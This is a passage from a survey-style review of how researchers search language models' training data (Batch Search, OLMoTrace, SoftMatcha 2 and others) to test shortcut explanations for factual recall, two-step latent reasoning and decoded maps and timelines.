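Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) wrote a tool called Batch Search for *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, a study of how word frequency relates to linear structure in models. The tool goes through the training data in the order the model saw it and records every appearance of each term. It counts two terms as co-occurring only if they appear in the same sequence. Counting 10,000 terms in about 2 trillion tokens took roughly a day on 900 CPUs.

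That is far more work than looking up a phrase in an index, but it can show how often a pair of terms had appeared in a model's training data by any point in training. An index of the whole corpus doesn't record the order in which the model was trained on the text. This order is useful for testing a shortcut explanation, because if a structure is already present in an early checkpoint, text used only later in training can't be responsible for it.

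Merullo and colleagues compared their sequence counts with WIMBD's document counts for the final checkpoint of the OLMo model. The slope of the line relating the two was 0.94, so the sequence counts were about 6% lower, which the researchers attribute to the document counts being too high. Document counts therefore seem to be a good approximation for well-documented facts such as capital cities, but the error could be much larger for a rare pair whose only shared document is very long.

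Batch Search also requires the exact training batches, which were available for OLMo but not for GPT-J, an older model trained on the Pile. The researchers therefore used WIMBD for GPT-J.

Duplicates also complicate counting. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the Pile's documents and about half of RedPajama's are duplicates. The Pile repeats some sources deliberately, and a model trained on it is trained on the repeats too, so the count for that model should include them. If another developer removed duplicates before training, the same count would overstate how often a fact appeared in that developer's training data.

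### From a response back to the training data

The tools so far start from a phrase that the researcher already suspects. OLMoTrace starts from a model's response and looks for parts of it in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models, whose complete training data is public. For the largest of these models at the time, that meant 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The system works in five steps:

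1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer matching stretch. A stretch can't run past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the longest and most unusual stretches. The system multiplies together the overall frequencies of a stretch's tokens and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
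3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each stretch. If there are more than ten, choose ten at random.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores how well a document's words match a query (here, the prompt and the response together).

Looking up every possible stretch would make the first step very slow, but sorting helps here too. Suppose the response contains "the cat ran" and the training data is the cat text. In the sorted list, "the cat ran" would go just before "the cat run". The suffix that shares the longest beginning with "the cat ran" must be next to this spot, so one search is enough to find that the longest match is "the cat".

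Liu and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens. Its first three steps, which do most of the computing, took 4.46 seconds per response on a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and 40 TB of solid-state disks.

A match shows that the model could have learned from the text, but not that the text caused the response. The developers warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of what the model wrote, or even as supporting evidence for it. In one of their examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and the line of its solution calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears word for word in its training data. The model may have memorised the line, but a model that could do the calculation would probably write the same one, since there are few other ways to write it. The match is about as likely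 either way, so it is little help in determining which happened.

Many matches are also only loosely related to the response. In an early version, a human expert rated the relevance of the retrieved documents from 0 to 3. The top-ranked document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. After some tuning, GPT-4o gave average ratings of 1.82 and 1.50 on the same scale.

OLMoTrace is also poorly suited to finding co-occurrence shortcuts. Its second step throws out short, common phrases. "Lindgren" and "Sweden" also usually have other words between them, so the pair often forms no matching stretch. WIMBD or Batch Search would be better for this kind of check.

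### Paraphrases and renamed variables

Small changes in wording can make exact search miss a source. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues tested this with computer code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets and renamed some variables and functions, as a programmer might when adapting borrowed code. Each frequently repeated word had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string. They then checked how highly OLMoTrace ranked the original snippet.

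Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives each fragment a score of 1 if the original comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores over all fragments. The table shows it as a percentage, next to the score of their own search method.

| Length of fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
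| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace does better on the shortest fragments because these rarely contain a renamed word. Longer fragments contain more names, and each renamed one splits the matching text into shorter pieces. Many other snippets share these pieces, so the original often fails to rank first.

The other method first uses a neural network to pick 100 candidates, then compares the set of small pieces in each candidate with the set in the fragment. The pieces don't have to form an unbroken stretch, so a renamed word affects the match less. Comparing the two methods' scores probably favours this one somewhat, because its scores come from a mixture of renamed and unchanged fragments. However, its average score fell by only 4 points when the chance of renaming rose from 10% to 60%, so the mixture is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 to 45 points.

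Ordinary language varies even more than code. A search for "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" would miss "the Swedish author Astrid Lindgren" and "Lindgren grew up in Småland". A search for documents that contain both "Lindgren" and "Sweden" could miss these too. Even if the exact sentence never appears in the corpus, the fact may appear many times in other words.

One remedy is to search for pieces of the query instead of the whole. To check whether a benchmark question is in a corpus, Xu and colleagues take 50-character pieces of it, starting a new one at each word, and measure what share of them occur in the corpus. They call a question clean if the share is below 20% and dirty if it is at least 80%. Changing one word affects only the pieces that include it. The pieces can come from different documents, though, so a question made of common phrases could get a high score even if the whole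 question never appeared in the corpus. The method would also miss a fully reworded question.

Another remedy is to match similar words as well as identical ones. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda et al., 2025) represents each word by a static word vector and treats two words as a match if their vectors are close enough. Its search for "John was born in" also finds "Robert was born in England", which would be useful for checking whether English-sounding names tend to appear with England. It also finds "Edward had died in May 1910", because words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors even when their meanings are opposite. A researcher counting birthplaces would have to remove such results.

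The first SoftMatcha could search billions of words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text. The main difficulty is that the number of possible variants of a phrase grows exponentially with its length. For "olympics gold medal", the program first lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. It extends the remaining ones with words similar to "gold", drops the combinations that don't occur, and does the same for "medal". Most combinations of words never occur in any text, so the list stays manageable. The program also allows extra or missing words, with only a small penalty for uninformative ones such as "the".

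In tests, 95% of these inexact searches finished within 0.28 seconds. Compression reduced the index from 56.0 TB to 21.6 TB.

SoftMatcha 2 still matches words in order, so it could miss a sentence that puts Sweden first and Lindgren last. Its results are also hard to use as counts, because the user can ask for a certain number of matching phrases, and the program then lowers its similarity threshold until it finds enough or reaches a minimum. Getting 20 matches therefore doesn't show that a phrase is common.

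The table compares the six main tools.

| Tool | Text searched | Hardware or storage | Time | What it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | 7 TB per trillion tokens | Under 20 milliseconds per count | The same tokens in the same order |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 TB | Index of 20 TB | 0.4 to 25 seconds per count | The same bytes in the same order |
| WIMBD | 35 TB | 224 CPUs and a server cluster | – | Terms in the same document |
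| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | 64 virtual CPUs, 40 TB of disks | 4.46 seconds per response | Long or unusual stretches, word for word |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens | Index of 21.6 TB | Under 0.3 seconds per search | Similar words in a similar order |
| Batch Search | 2 trillion tokens | 900 CPUs | About a day for 10,000 terms | Terms in the same training sequence |

### When the real training data is missing

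All of these tools need the training text, but for most models, including some long studied in interpretability research, researchers have only a proxy corpus. Elazar and colleagues matched ten corpora with well-known models, and for six of the corpora, the model had not trained on the exact version they searched. One of these models is GPT-2, whose training data OpenAI never released, so researchers use OpenWebText, a public imitation.

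How much a zero count in a proxy means depends on how common the pair would be in the real corpus. Suppose that k documents in the real corpus mention both terms, and that each has an independent chance c of also being in the proxy. Then

P(no matches in the proxy) = (1 − c)^k

If c is 0.3, a pair found in 20 real documents would be absent from the proxy less than 0.1% of the time, so a zero count is good evidence that the pair isn't that common in the real corpus. But a pair found in only 3 would be absent 34% of the time, so the evidence is weakest for obscure people and rare facts, which a model may have to learn from a handful of documents.

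In practice, whole collections tend to be missing at once, so the missing documents aren't independent. *Koala* (Vu, He and colleagues, 2023) indexed the training data of Meta's OPT models, except for one collection of stories that was no longer public. A pair that occurred only in those stories would have a count of zero in the index, no matter how often OPT was trained on it.

A similar gap affects some new models that qualify as open source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained mostly on public text but also on a commercially licensed German corpus that its developers can't share. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows this as long as the developers document the data. Someone checking what the model learned about a German politician could search nearly all of its training data and still miss the most relevant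 part.

Even when a proxy contains a pair, the pair's count can differ from its count in the real corpus, because developers filter the same web pages differently and may repeat the sources they consider best.

### Which models researchers can check in late 2026

A small group of models comes with everything a data check needs. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, a ranking by a company that tests AI models, gives full marks for access to training data to several families:

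- Olmo 3 and 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)
- Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions
- K2-V2 and K2 Think V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models

The European Open Source AI Index, which also covers code, documentation and licences, ranks Apertus and Olmo 3 near the top too, along with YuLan-Mini, SmolLM3 and the older BLOOMZ.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) added to the group in October with *Apertus 1.5*, which has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download all the datasets they used. However, the new version also learned from images and recordings, which a text search doesn't cover. The developers also trained the original version in a way that suppresses verbatim memorisation, so a response with few exact matches could still depend heavily on particular documents.

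AMD's Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of the model's data mixtures and of checkpoints from every major stage of training.

Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, may be the most useful new release for controlled studies. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents it as a successor to Pythia, and the release includes the training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest model was pretrained on 423 billion tokens, so an infini-gram index of that text would need only about 3 TB. Pretraining this model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so retraining it on altered data is also practical.

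Developers of most prominent open models publish the weights (the learned parameters) but not the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The models with public data are also much weaker than the best closed ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, although its weights had not yet been released. None of the models with full marks for data access has a score on the current index. The closest comparison is Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 14. NVIDIA has made a substantial part of that model's data public.

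Other comparisons give similar results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Models with public data trail further. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the Apertus report that such models are less capable than their open-weight peers. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, which announced the model family of that name in November 2025, described the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as narrowing the gap to open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 3 32B. Those similar-sized models were already far smaller than the leading models.

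Outside researchers usually have neither the training data nor the internals of a closed model. They can examine the internals of an open-weight model but have to search a proxy corpus. They need a model such as Olmo 3, whose weights and training data are both public, to find a structure inside the model and then look for its source in the actual training text.

If Olmo 3 has learned a shortcut, ordinary pretraining can produce it. A stronger closed model has probably learned from much of the same web text, so there is good reason to suspect it learned the same shortcut, though it may have stopped relying on it. The model's size alone isn't enough to tell. In Wang and colleagues' study of Pythia, larger models followed the statistics of their corpus more closely on trivia questions but less closely on exam questions. Finding no shortcut in Olmo 3 doesn't rule one out in a stronger model either,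 because the stronger model may have learned patterns that Olmo 3 missed.

When a model's weights are public but its pretraining text is not, estimates of term frequency can partly substitute for the text. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate how often a term occurred in pretraining from how well a simple linear formula reproduced the language model's handling of related facts. The estimates were approximate, but the method carried over to a language model with a different corpus. Such estimates would be a poor test of a shortcut explanation, however, because it would be circular to infer from a model's internal structure that a pair was common and then use that frequency to explain the structure.

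Developers of closed models could run proper checks themselves, since they have the model internals and the training data. OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data. Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because at 7 bytes per token, an index of even the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models would take up only about 105 TB.

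## Factual recall and two-step reasoning re-examined with data checks

Two well-known claims about how language models work internally are that certain layers recall facts and that models can combine two facts without writing out the steps. The evidence for both came largely from correct answers, which a model can also reach through shortcuts. Researchers have since rechecked both claims, partly by searching public text and partly with less demanding substitutes for a search.

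### The layers that seemed to recall facts

The claim about layers comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced causal tracing. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To corrupt the prompt, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and they then restore one activation at a time. The importance of each activation, which they call its indirect effect, is

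P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP sublayers' contributions at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

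Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts. In their account, these layers take a representation of the subject at the last token of its name and output what the model has memorised about it, and attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, although the earliest attention layers also mattered in that model, probably because they combine the tokens of a name.

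They also edited the weights of a single middle MLP layer to make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris. This shows that those weights can hold a new association, but it is weaker evidence about where the old one was stored. Tracing and editing may test different things, as Saynova and colleagues note.

### What the prompts behind the claim contained

Saynova and colleagues inspected the 1,209 prompts that they give as the basis for this conclusion. GPT-2 XL completes all of them correctly.

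They found 510 prompts that the model could have answered with a heuristic. The wording favoured the answer in 335 of these, the person's name did in 155, and both did in 20. Some prompts practically contain the answer. For example, the next word after "professionally plays the sport of ice" is going to be "hockey", whoever the person is.

The subjects of 365 prompts, including 172 of the 510, had popularity scores below 1,000, based on Wikipedia page views in 2019. Saynova and colleagues considered these facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. A few prompts had no score. That left about 478 prompts, or 40% of the total, as likely cases of exact recall.

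This figure is rough because the filters show only that a heuristic was available. To detect name bias, the researchers asked the model in which country or city the person's full name is common. A model that had stored Astrid Lindgren's nationality might well answer "Sweden", and the filter would count real recall as name bias. The filters also miss some heuristics, as when GPT-2 XL linked an invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

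Some independent evidence supports the wording filter. If an answer comes from the wording, adding noise to the subject should do little damage, and the damage was smaller for the prompts that the filter flagged (a rank correlation of −0.41). The noise made the answer more likely in 22 prompts, 18 of which the filter had flagged.

### Tracing recall, heuristics and guesswork separately

Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets, called PRISM, to separate four scenarios. They made one version each for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, since a fact that one model has memorised may be guesswork for another. They put each fact into several differently worded prompts and sorted the results as follows:

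- Exact recall: the subject is real and has a popularity score above 1,000. The correct answer is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and no heuristic filter flags it.
- Heuristics: the subject is invented. The same answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, and the filters detect exactly one type of heuristic.
- Guesswork: the subject is real but obscure, and the answer makes the top three for only one wording.
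- Ordinary text: the prompt is the start of a Wikipedia sentence that continues with an ordinary word instead of a name or number.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The last column comes from a separate experiment that blocked the last token from attending to the subject and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

| Scenario | Example | Most important activations in tracing | Fall in probability |
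|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | Middle MLPs, last token of the subject | 80% |
| Heuristics | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of *Japan* | No decisive position | Almost none |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* (in fact Berlin) | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% |
| Ordinary text | Nara also enjoyed success in *the* | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% |

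The original conclusion therefore held for exact recall, where the pattern was even clearer than in the mixed data, but not for the other scenarios. Saynova and colleagues attribute guesswork and heuristic answers to late MLP sublayers at the last token. For heuristics, they base this on the blocked-attention experiment and on another in which they converted each sublayer's output into its most likely token, rather than on tracing. In the second experiment, the MLP sublayers at the last token often produced the answer.

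Blocking attention to the name lowered the probability of the answer based on name bias only slightly, which is puzzling because such an answer has to depend on the name. Perhaps the model's representations of the words between the name and the end of the prompt already contained the information. The researchers leave this for further analysis.

They also traced a mixture of prompts, with about a third each of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. The average showed the original pattern, with a peak at the middle MLPs, even though two-thirds of the prompts did not show it when traced separately. The exact-recall prompts may dominate the average because the model tends to be more confident on them. Anyone who saw only the average could easily conclude that the model looks up every answer in the same place.

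This is strong evidence that causal tracing gives different results for different kinds of prompt. A small classifier could identify the scenario from the tracing results 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It is less clear that the difference between recall and heuristics explains these results, because they also changed when the researchers chose answers that the model considered unlikely, and the exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL covers only 191 different facts.

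The scenarios also differ in how familiar the subjects are. Exact recall involves popular subjects, guesswork involves obscure ones, and heuristics involve people who do not exist. The middle MLPs might respond strongly to any familiar name, whether or not the model uses a stored fact about that person.

Page views can't separate these possibilities because they measure how many people looked up a subject, not how often the training text states a fact about it. Views from 2019 also include interest in people who became famous after GPT-2's training text was collected. With access to the training corpus, a researcher could count how often Lindgren is mentioned and how many documents give her birthplace. The researcher could then compare two groups of people who are mentioned equally often, one whose birthplaces are stated in many documents and one whose birthplaces are stated in almost none.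 If the peak at the middle MLPs appeared for both groups, it would probably reflect familiarity with the name. GPT-2's corpus is not public, so this test would need a model with a public corpus, such as Olmo 3.

### Estimating the effect of co-occurrence without retraining

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how corpus counts affect the predictions of BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They took the counts from the Wikipedia articles and books on which these models trained. They considered retraining on altered text impractical, so they made their estimates from the existing corpus and models.

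They tested three statistics:

- whether the exact sentence that states the fact appears in the training text
- which answer appears most often with the wording of the prompt, whatever the subject
- which answer appears most often in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the wording

A correlation between co-occurrence and a model's answers would not show that the model relies on co-occurrence. Paris and France appear together so often partly because Paris is the capital of France, so a model that has learned this fact and a model that relies on co-occurrence will give the same answer. Elazar and colleagues therefore added prompts, called anti-patterns, that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. For example, the browser Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. A model that ignored the wording would answer "Apple" to both "Safari is a product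 of" and "Safari was sold to". In one of their examples, the model answers "Apple" to the first prompt but "Boeing" to the second, so the wording has at least some effect on its answer.

They compared the answer that co-occurs most with each subject to the next most common one. Because a pair's overall frequency could distort the comparison, they sorted pairs into five frequency bands, made the comparison within each band, and averaged the results:

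effect = Σ over bands [P(chosen | most common answer, band) − P(chosen | other answer, band)] × P(band)

This is backdoor adjustment, a standard method for estimating causal effects without an experiment. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. The MultiBERTs are 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points and with different data orders.

| Model | Exact sentence | Wording and answer | Subject and answer |
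|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| MultiBERTs (average) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

A model that always chose the answer that co-occurs most often with the subject would score 100 in the last column, and one that always answered correctly would score 0.2. Models with random parameters scored close to zero. The effect of subject-answer co-occurrence in BERT is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the test items. The effect hardly varied among the 25 MultiBERTs.

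Claiming that the statistic affects the model's answer requires the much stronger assumption that the researchers measured everything that influences both. Elazar and colleagues say that nobody can test this assumption. When a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", the method treats this as reliance on co-occurrence, but a model that had stored the capital of France and overlooked the word "not" would give the same answer. The results are better evidence that these models often overlook the wording than that they lack stored facts.

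The averages also hide large differences between relations. In the MultiBERTs, the effect of subject-answer co-occurrence was 57.6 points for capitals and 50.8 for continents, but only 1.9 for places of birth. So for a prompt like the one about Lindgren, sentence-level co-occurrence is unlikely to explain the answer, at least in BERT, though name bias still could.

In the retrained RoBERTa, the effect of subject-answer co-occurrence levelled off after about 20 of the 83 passes through the training text and did not fade. The effect of co-occurrence did fade in Wu and colleagues' experiments on words and scenes, so a simple statistic loses influence with further training in some cases but not all.

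### Combining two facts without written steps

In a two-step question, usually called a two-hop question in the literature, a model needs the answer to one question before it can answer the next. Yang and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate answer is 1984, and Los Angeles hosted that year's Games, so the final answer is the United States. If the model has to name the country immediately, it can't write down "1984" and must do any intermediate work in its activations.

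A correct answer doesn't show that the model reasoned in two steps, because it may simply associate Johansson with the United States. The United States is also a good guess for any question about hosting the Olympics.

Yang and colleagues built their test set, SOCRATES, to exclude such cases. They dropped questions whose subject and final answer appeared in the same document, as well as questions that models could guess, which left 7,232. By their criteria, 85% of the questions in an earlier two-step set were open to shortcuts.

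They then measured how often a model answered the two-step question correctly, counting only cases where it could answer both single questions. This excluded failures caused by a missing fact, such as Johansson's birth year. The best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but about 5% of the time when it was a year. The same models did much better when they could write out their steps, so they had the necessary facts but often failed to combine them without writing.

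Yang and colleagues also examined the activations and found a representation of the intermediate answer more often for the kinds of question on which models did well. Together with the filtering, this is good evidence that models combine facts silently when the intermediate answer is a country. The activation result alone would be weaker evidence, because a model might retrieve an intermediate answer without using it.

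### A filter that needs no corpus

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for shortcuts by changing the prompt. They generated 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", which requires the model to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They tested each question with two shortened prompts:

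- "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song. If the model still says "Yoko Ono", it may simply be naming a famous spouse.
- "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the relation between the song and Lennon. If the model still says "Yoko Ono", it may be relying on an association between her and the song.

They dropped any question for which either prompt produced the right answer. This removed only 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The corpus search would be much stricter. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many documents, so the search would rule out that question even if a model answered it by first recalling Lennon.

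The prompt test measures what a particular model does, and it works even when nobody outside the developer has seen the training data. However, asking for a song's spouse is odd, and a model may respond with something unrelated even if the full question would trigger the association. The test also considers only the model's first choice. Passing it is therefore weaker evidence against a shortcut than finding no shared document in a large corpus. The two methods complement each other because the corpus search checks whether a shortcut was available in the text, and the prompt test checks whether the model readily uses it.

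Biran and colleagues studied six Llama and Pythia models with up to 70 billion parameters. To see what an activation contained, they inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe it in words. The researchers could read the intermediate answer at the end of the phrase describing the first step, such as "the performer of Imagine", for 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. The intermediate answer usually appeared in early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers at the end of the original prompt.

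The intermediate answer was almost as easy to find when the model failed as when it succeeded. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it appeared in 46% of both successes and failures, but on average it first appeared at layer 9 in successes and layer 12 in failures. Four of the six models showed some delay in failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes earlier work in which models retrieved the intermediate answer but later layers often did not use it. Detecting "John Lennon" with a probe therefore can't establish that the model used Lennon to reach Yoko Ono.

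Biran and colleagues suspected that the models failed because they reached the intermediate answer too late to use it, since the later layers may lack facts that the earlier ones hold. They tested this by inserting an activation from a later layer at an earlier layer and letting the model continue from there. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

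The result supports their explanation, but the criterion was generous. They counted a question as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such combinations, so some of the corrections may have happened by chance.

### Silent reasoning in 2025 and 2026

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at reasoning without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. On the two-step questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and the older GPT-4 scored 9.7%.

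Gemini and Opus did best when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. The improvement from filler would be hard to explain if the model were only retrieving a direct association between Tesla and an element.

Greenblatt designed the questions to make shortcuts unlikely, but did not search a corpus to check. The questions join facts that have little to do with each other, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Tesla and the right element surely appear together in some documents, such as long lists of scientific facts, but there is no obvious reason for a model to associate Tesla more strongly with that element than with others, so their co-occurrence should not help it find the answer.

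These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, who counted only questions for which the model knew both facts. Still, Greenblatt's questions often have numbers as intermediate answers, so they are more like the questions about years, on which the best earlier models scored about 5%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning. Greenblatt marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

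Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, found a further large improvement. The most informative questions form a series, and each ends with the same steps: find the airport that serves a certain capital, take the surname of the inventor it is named after, count the letters, and name the element with that atomic number. Each question describes the capital less directly than the one before. Both models had to answer immediately, and the developer's interface reported no reasoning tokens.

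| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Through the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Through the city where Albert Einstein was born | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, as expected if each step could fail. A direct association between Einstein and the final element would not predict this pattern across the series. Subramani made up many of the questions for the test, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. But some steps may still be shortcuts. For example, Belgrade and its airport's name often appear together, so a model might go from one to the other without treating it as a separate step. The study covers only 24 prompts, each repeated at least 20 times, and Subramani describes it as unsystematic.

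Subramani suggests that Astra benefits from being a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. That would fit Biran and colleagues' results, since a loop gives the model another chance to use facts stored in early layers.

Looping alone isn't enough, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small models on an artificial corpus and asked two-step questions whose intermediate answer appeared in no two-step training example. Both a standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of them correctly. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the intermediate answer to the second loop as a token. Two of the three variants answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, these models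 improved at first but then got worse, even though they still recalled both facts.

This result suggests that it may matter how many other two-step statements in the corpus pass through the same intermediate answer, which SOCRATES does not control for. Even if the corpus never mentions the subject and the final answer together, a model may learn from those other statements how to use the intermediate answer. This would be a real ability, but a narrower one than combining any two facts it knows. Countries probably appear in far more such statements than individual years do, which might help explain the gap between 80% and 5%. Nobody has yet published the counts that would test this.

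Studies that avoid stored facts give mixed results. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put the necessary facts about three people's birth years into the prompt, so the models only had to follow one link and read off a year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. By contrast, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of the relevant facts, and it answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the tables and the question.

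*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-27B examples that paired a starting item with a final answer but never mentioned the link between them. With 20 examples, the model reached high accuracy on new items, and its activations suggested that it computed the link before the answer.

### Invented facts as an alternative to filtering

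*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) removes the need for a corpus search by teaching models invented facts. Since no earlier text contains these facts, a model can't have learned an association between the subject and the final answer. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but models could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining.

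The successes are excellent evidence of silent reasoning. The failures are harder to interpret, because the models learned the invented facts in a short period of extra training and may store them differently from facts that appear in many contexts during pretraining. Greenblatt makes the same point and prefers natural facts for this reason, but natural facts may allow the shortcut that invented facts rule out.

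### Does filtering leave unusual questions?

A filter like the one for SOCRATES also changes the mix of questions. "United States" appears in so many documents that hardly any question about a well-known person would pass with that as the final answer, and the Johansson question would fail. The remaining questions probably involve less famous subjects and less common answers. A model may have learned facts about these subjects well enough to answer a direct question but not well enough to use those facts in a second step.

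Models succeeded about a third as often on the filtered questions as on comparable unfiltered ones. Shortcuts may have inflated the unfiltered score, or the filtered questions may be harder. Requiring the model to recall both facts reduces this possible difference in difficulty but doesn't remove it, because a model can recall one fact much more reliably than another.

Greenblatt's results show how much the selection of questions can matter. On a subset of questions about better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, shrinking the gap between them from 29 points to 1.

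The filter is less likely to explain the difference between countries and years, because both kinds of question went through it. It could contribute only if it made the questions about years harder than those about countries.

With a fully public corpus, researchers could match questions on how common their subjects, answers and individual facts are, so that they differ only in whether the subject and final answer appear in the same document. A large accuracy gap would point to shortcuts, and retraining without the shared documents would test that directly. Until someone does this, success on a filtered question is good evidence that a model can combine facts silently, but the success rate on those questions is a poor estimate of how often it does so on ordinary ones.

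## Maps, timelines and emotions decoded from activations, compared with word vectors

Researchers have decoded quantities such as latitude and year from language models' activations, and some have taken this as evidence that models build maps and timelines. The shortcut explanation is that neighbouring places appear in text alongside similar words, as do people of the same era.

### Latitude and longitude from a name

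Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea". They took the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for the year of death of 37,539 historical figures, and for four smaller-scale or more recent datasets, including places in New York City. They then tested the probes on names that were not in the probes' training data, using the score

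R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probes scored 0.91 on places and 0.84 on years of death, but only 0.36 on locations within New York City. Nonlinear probes did barely better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model" and do not just learn superficial statistics.

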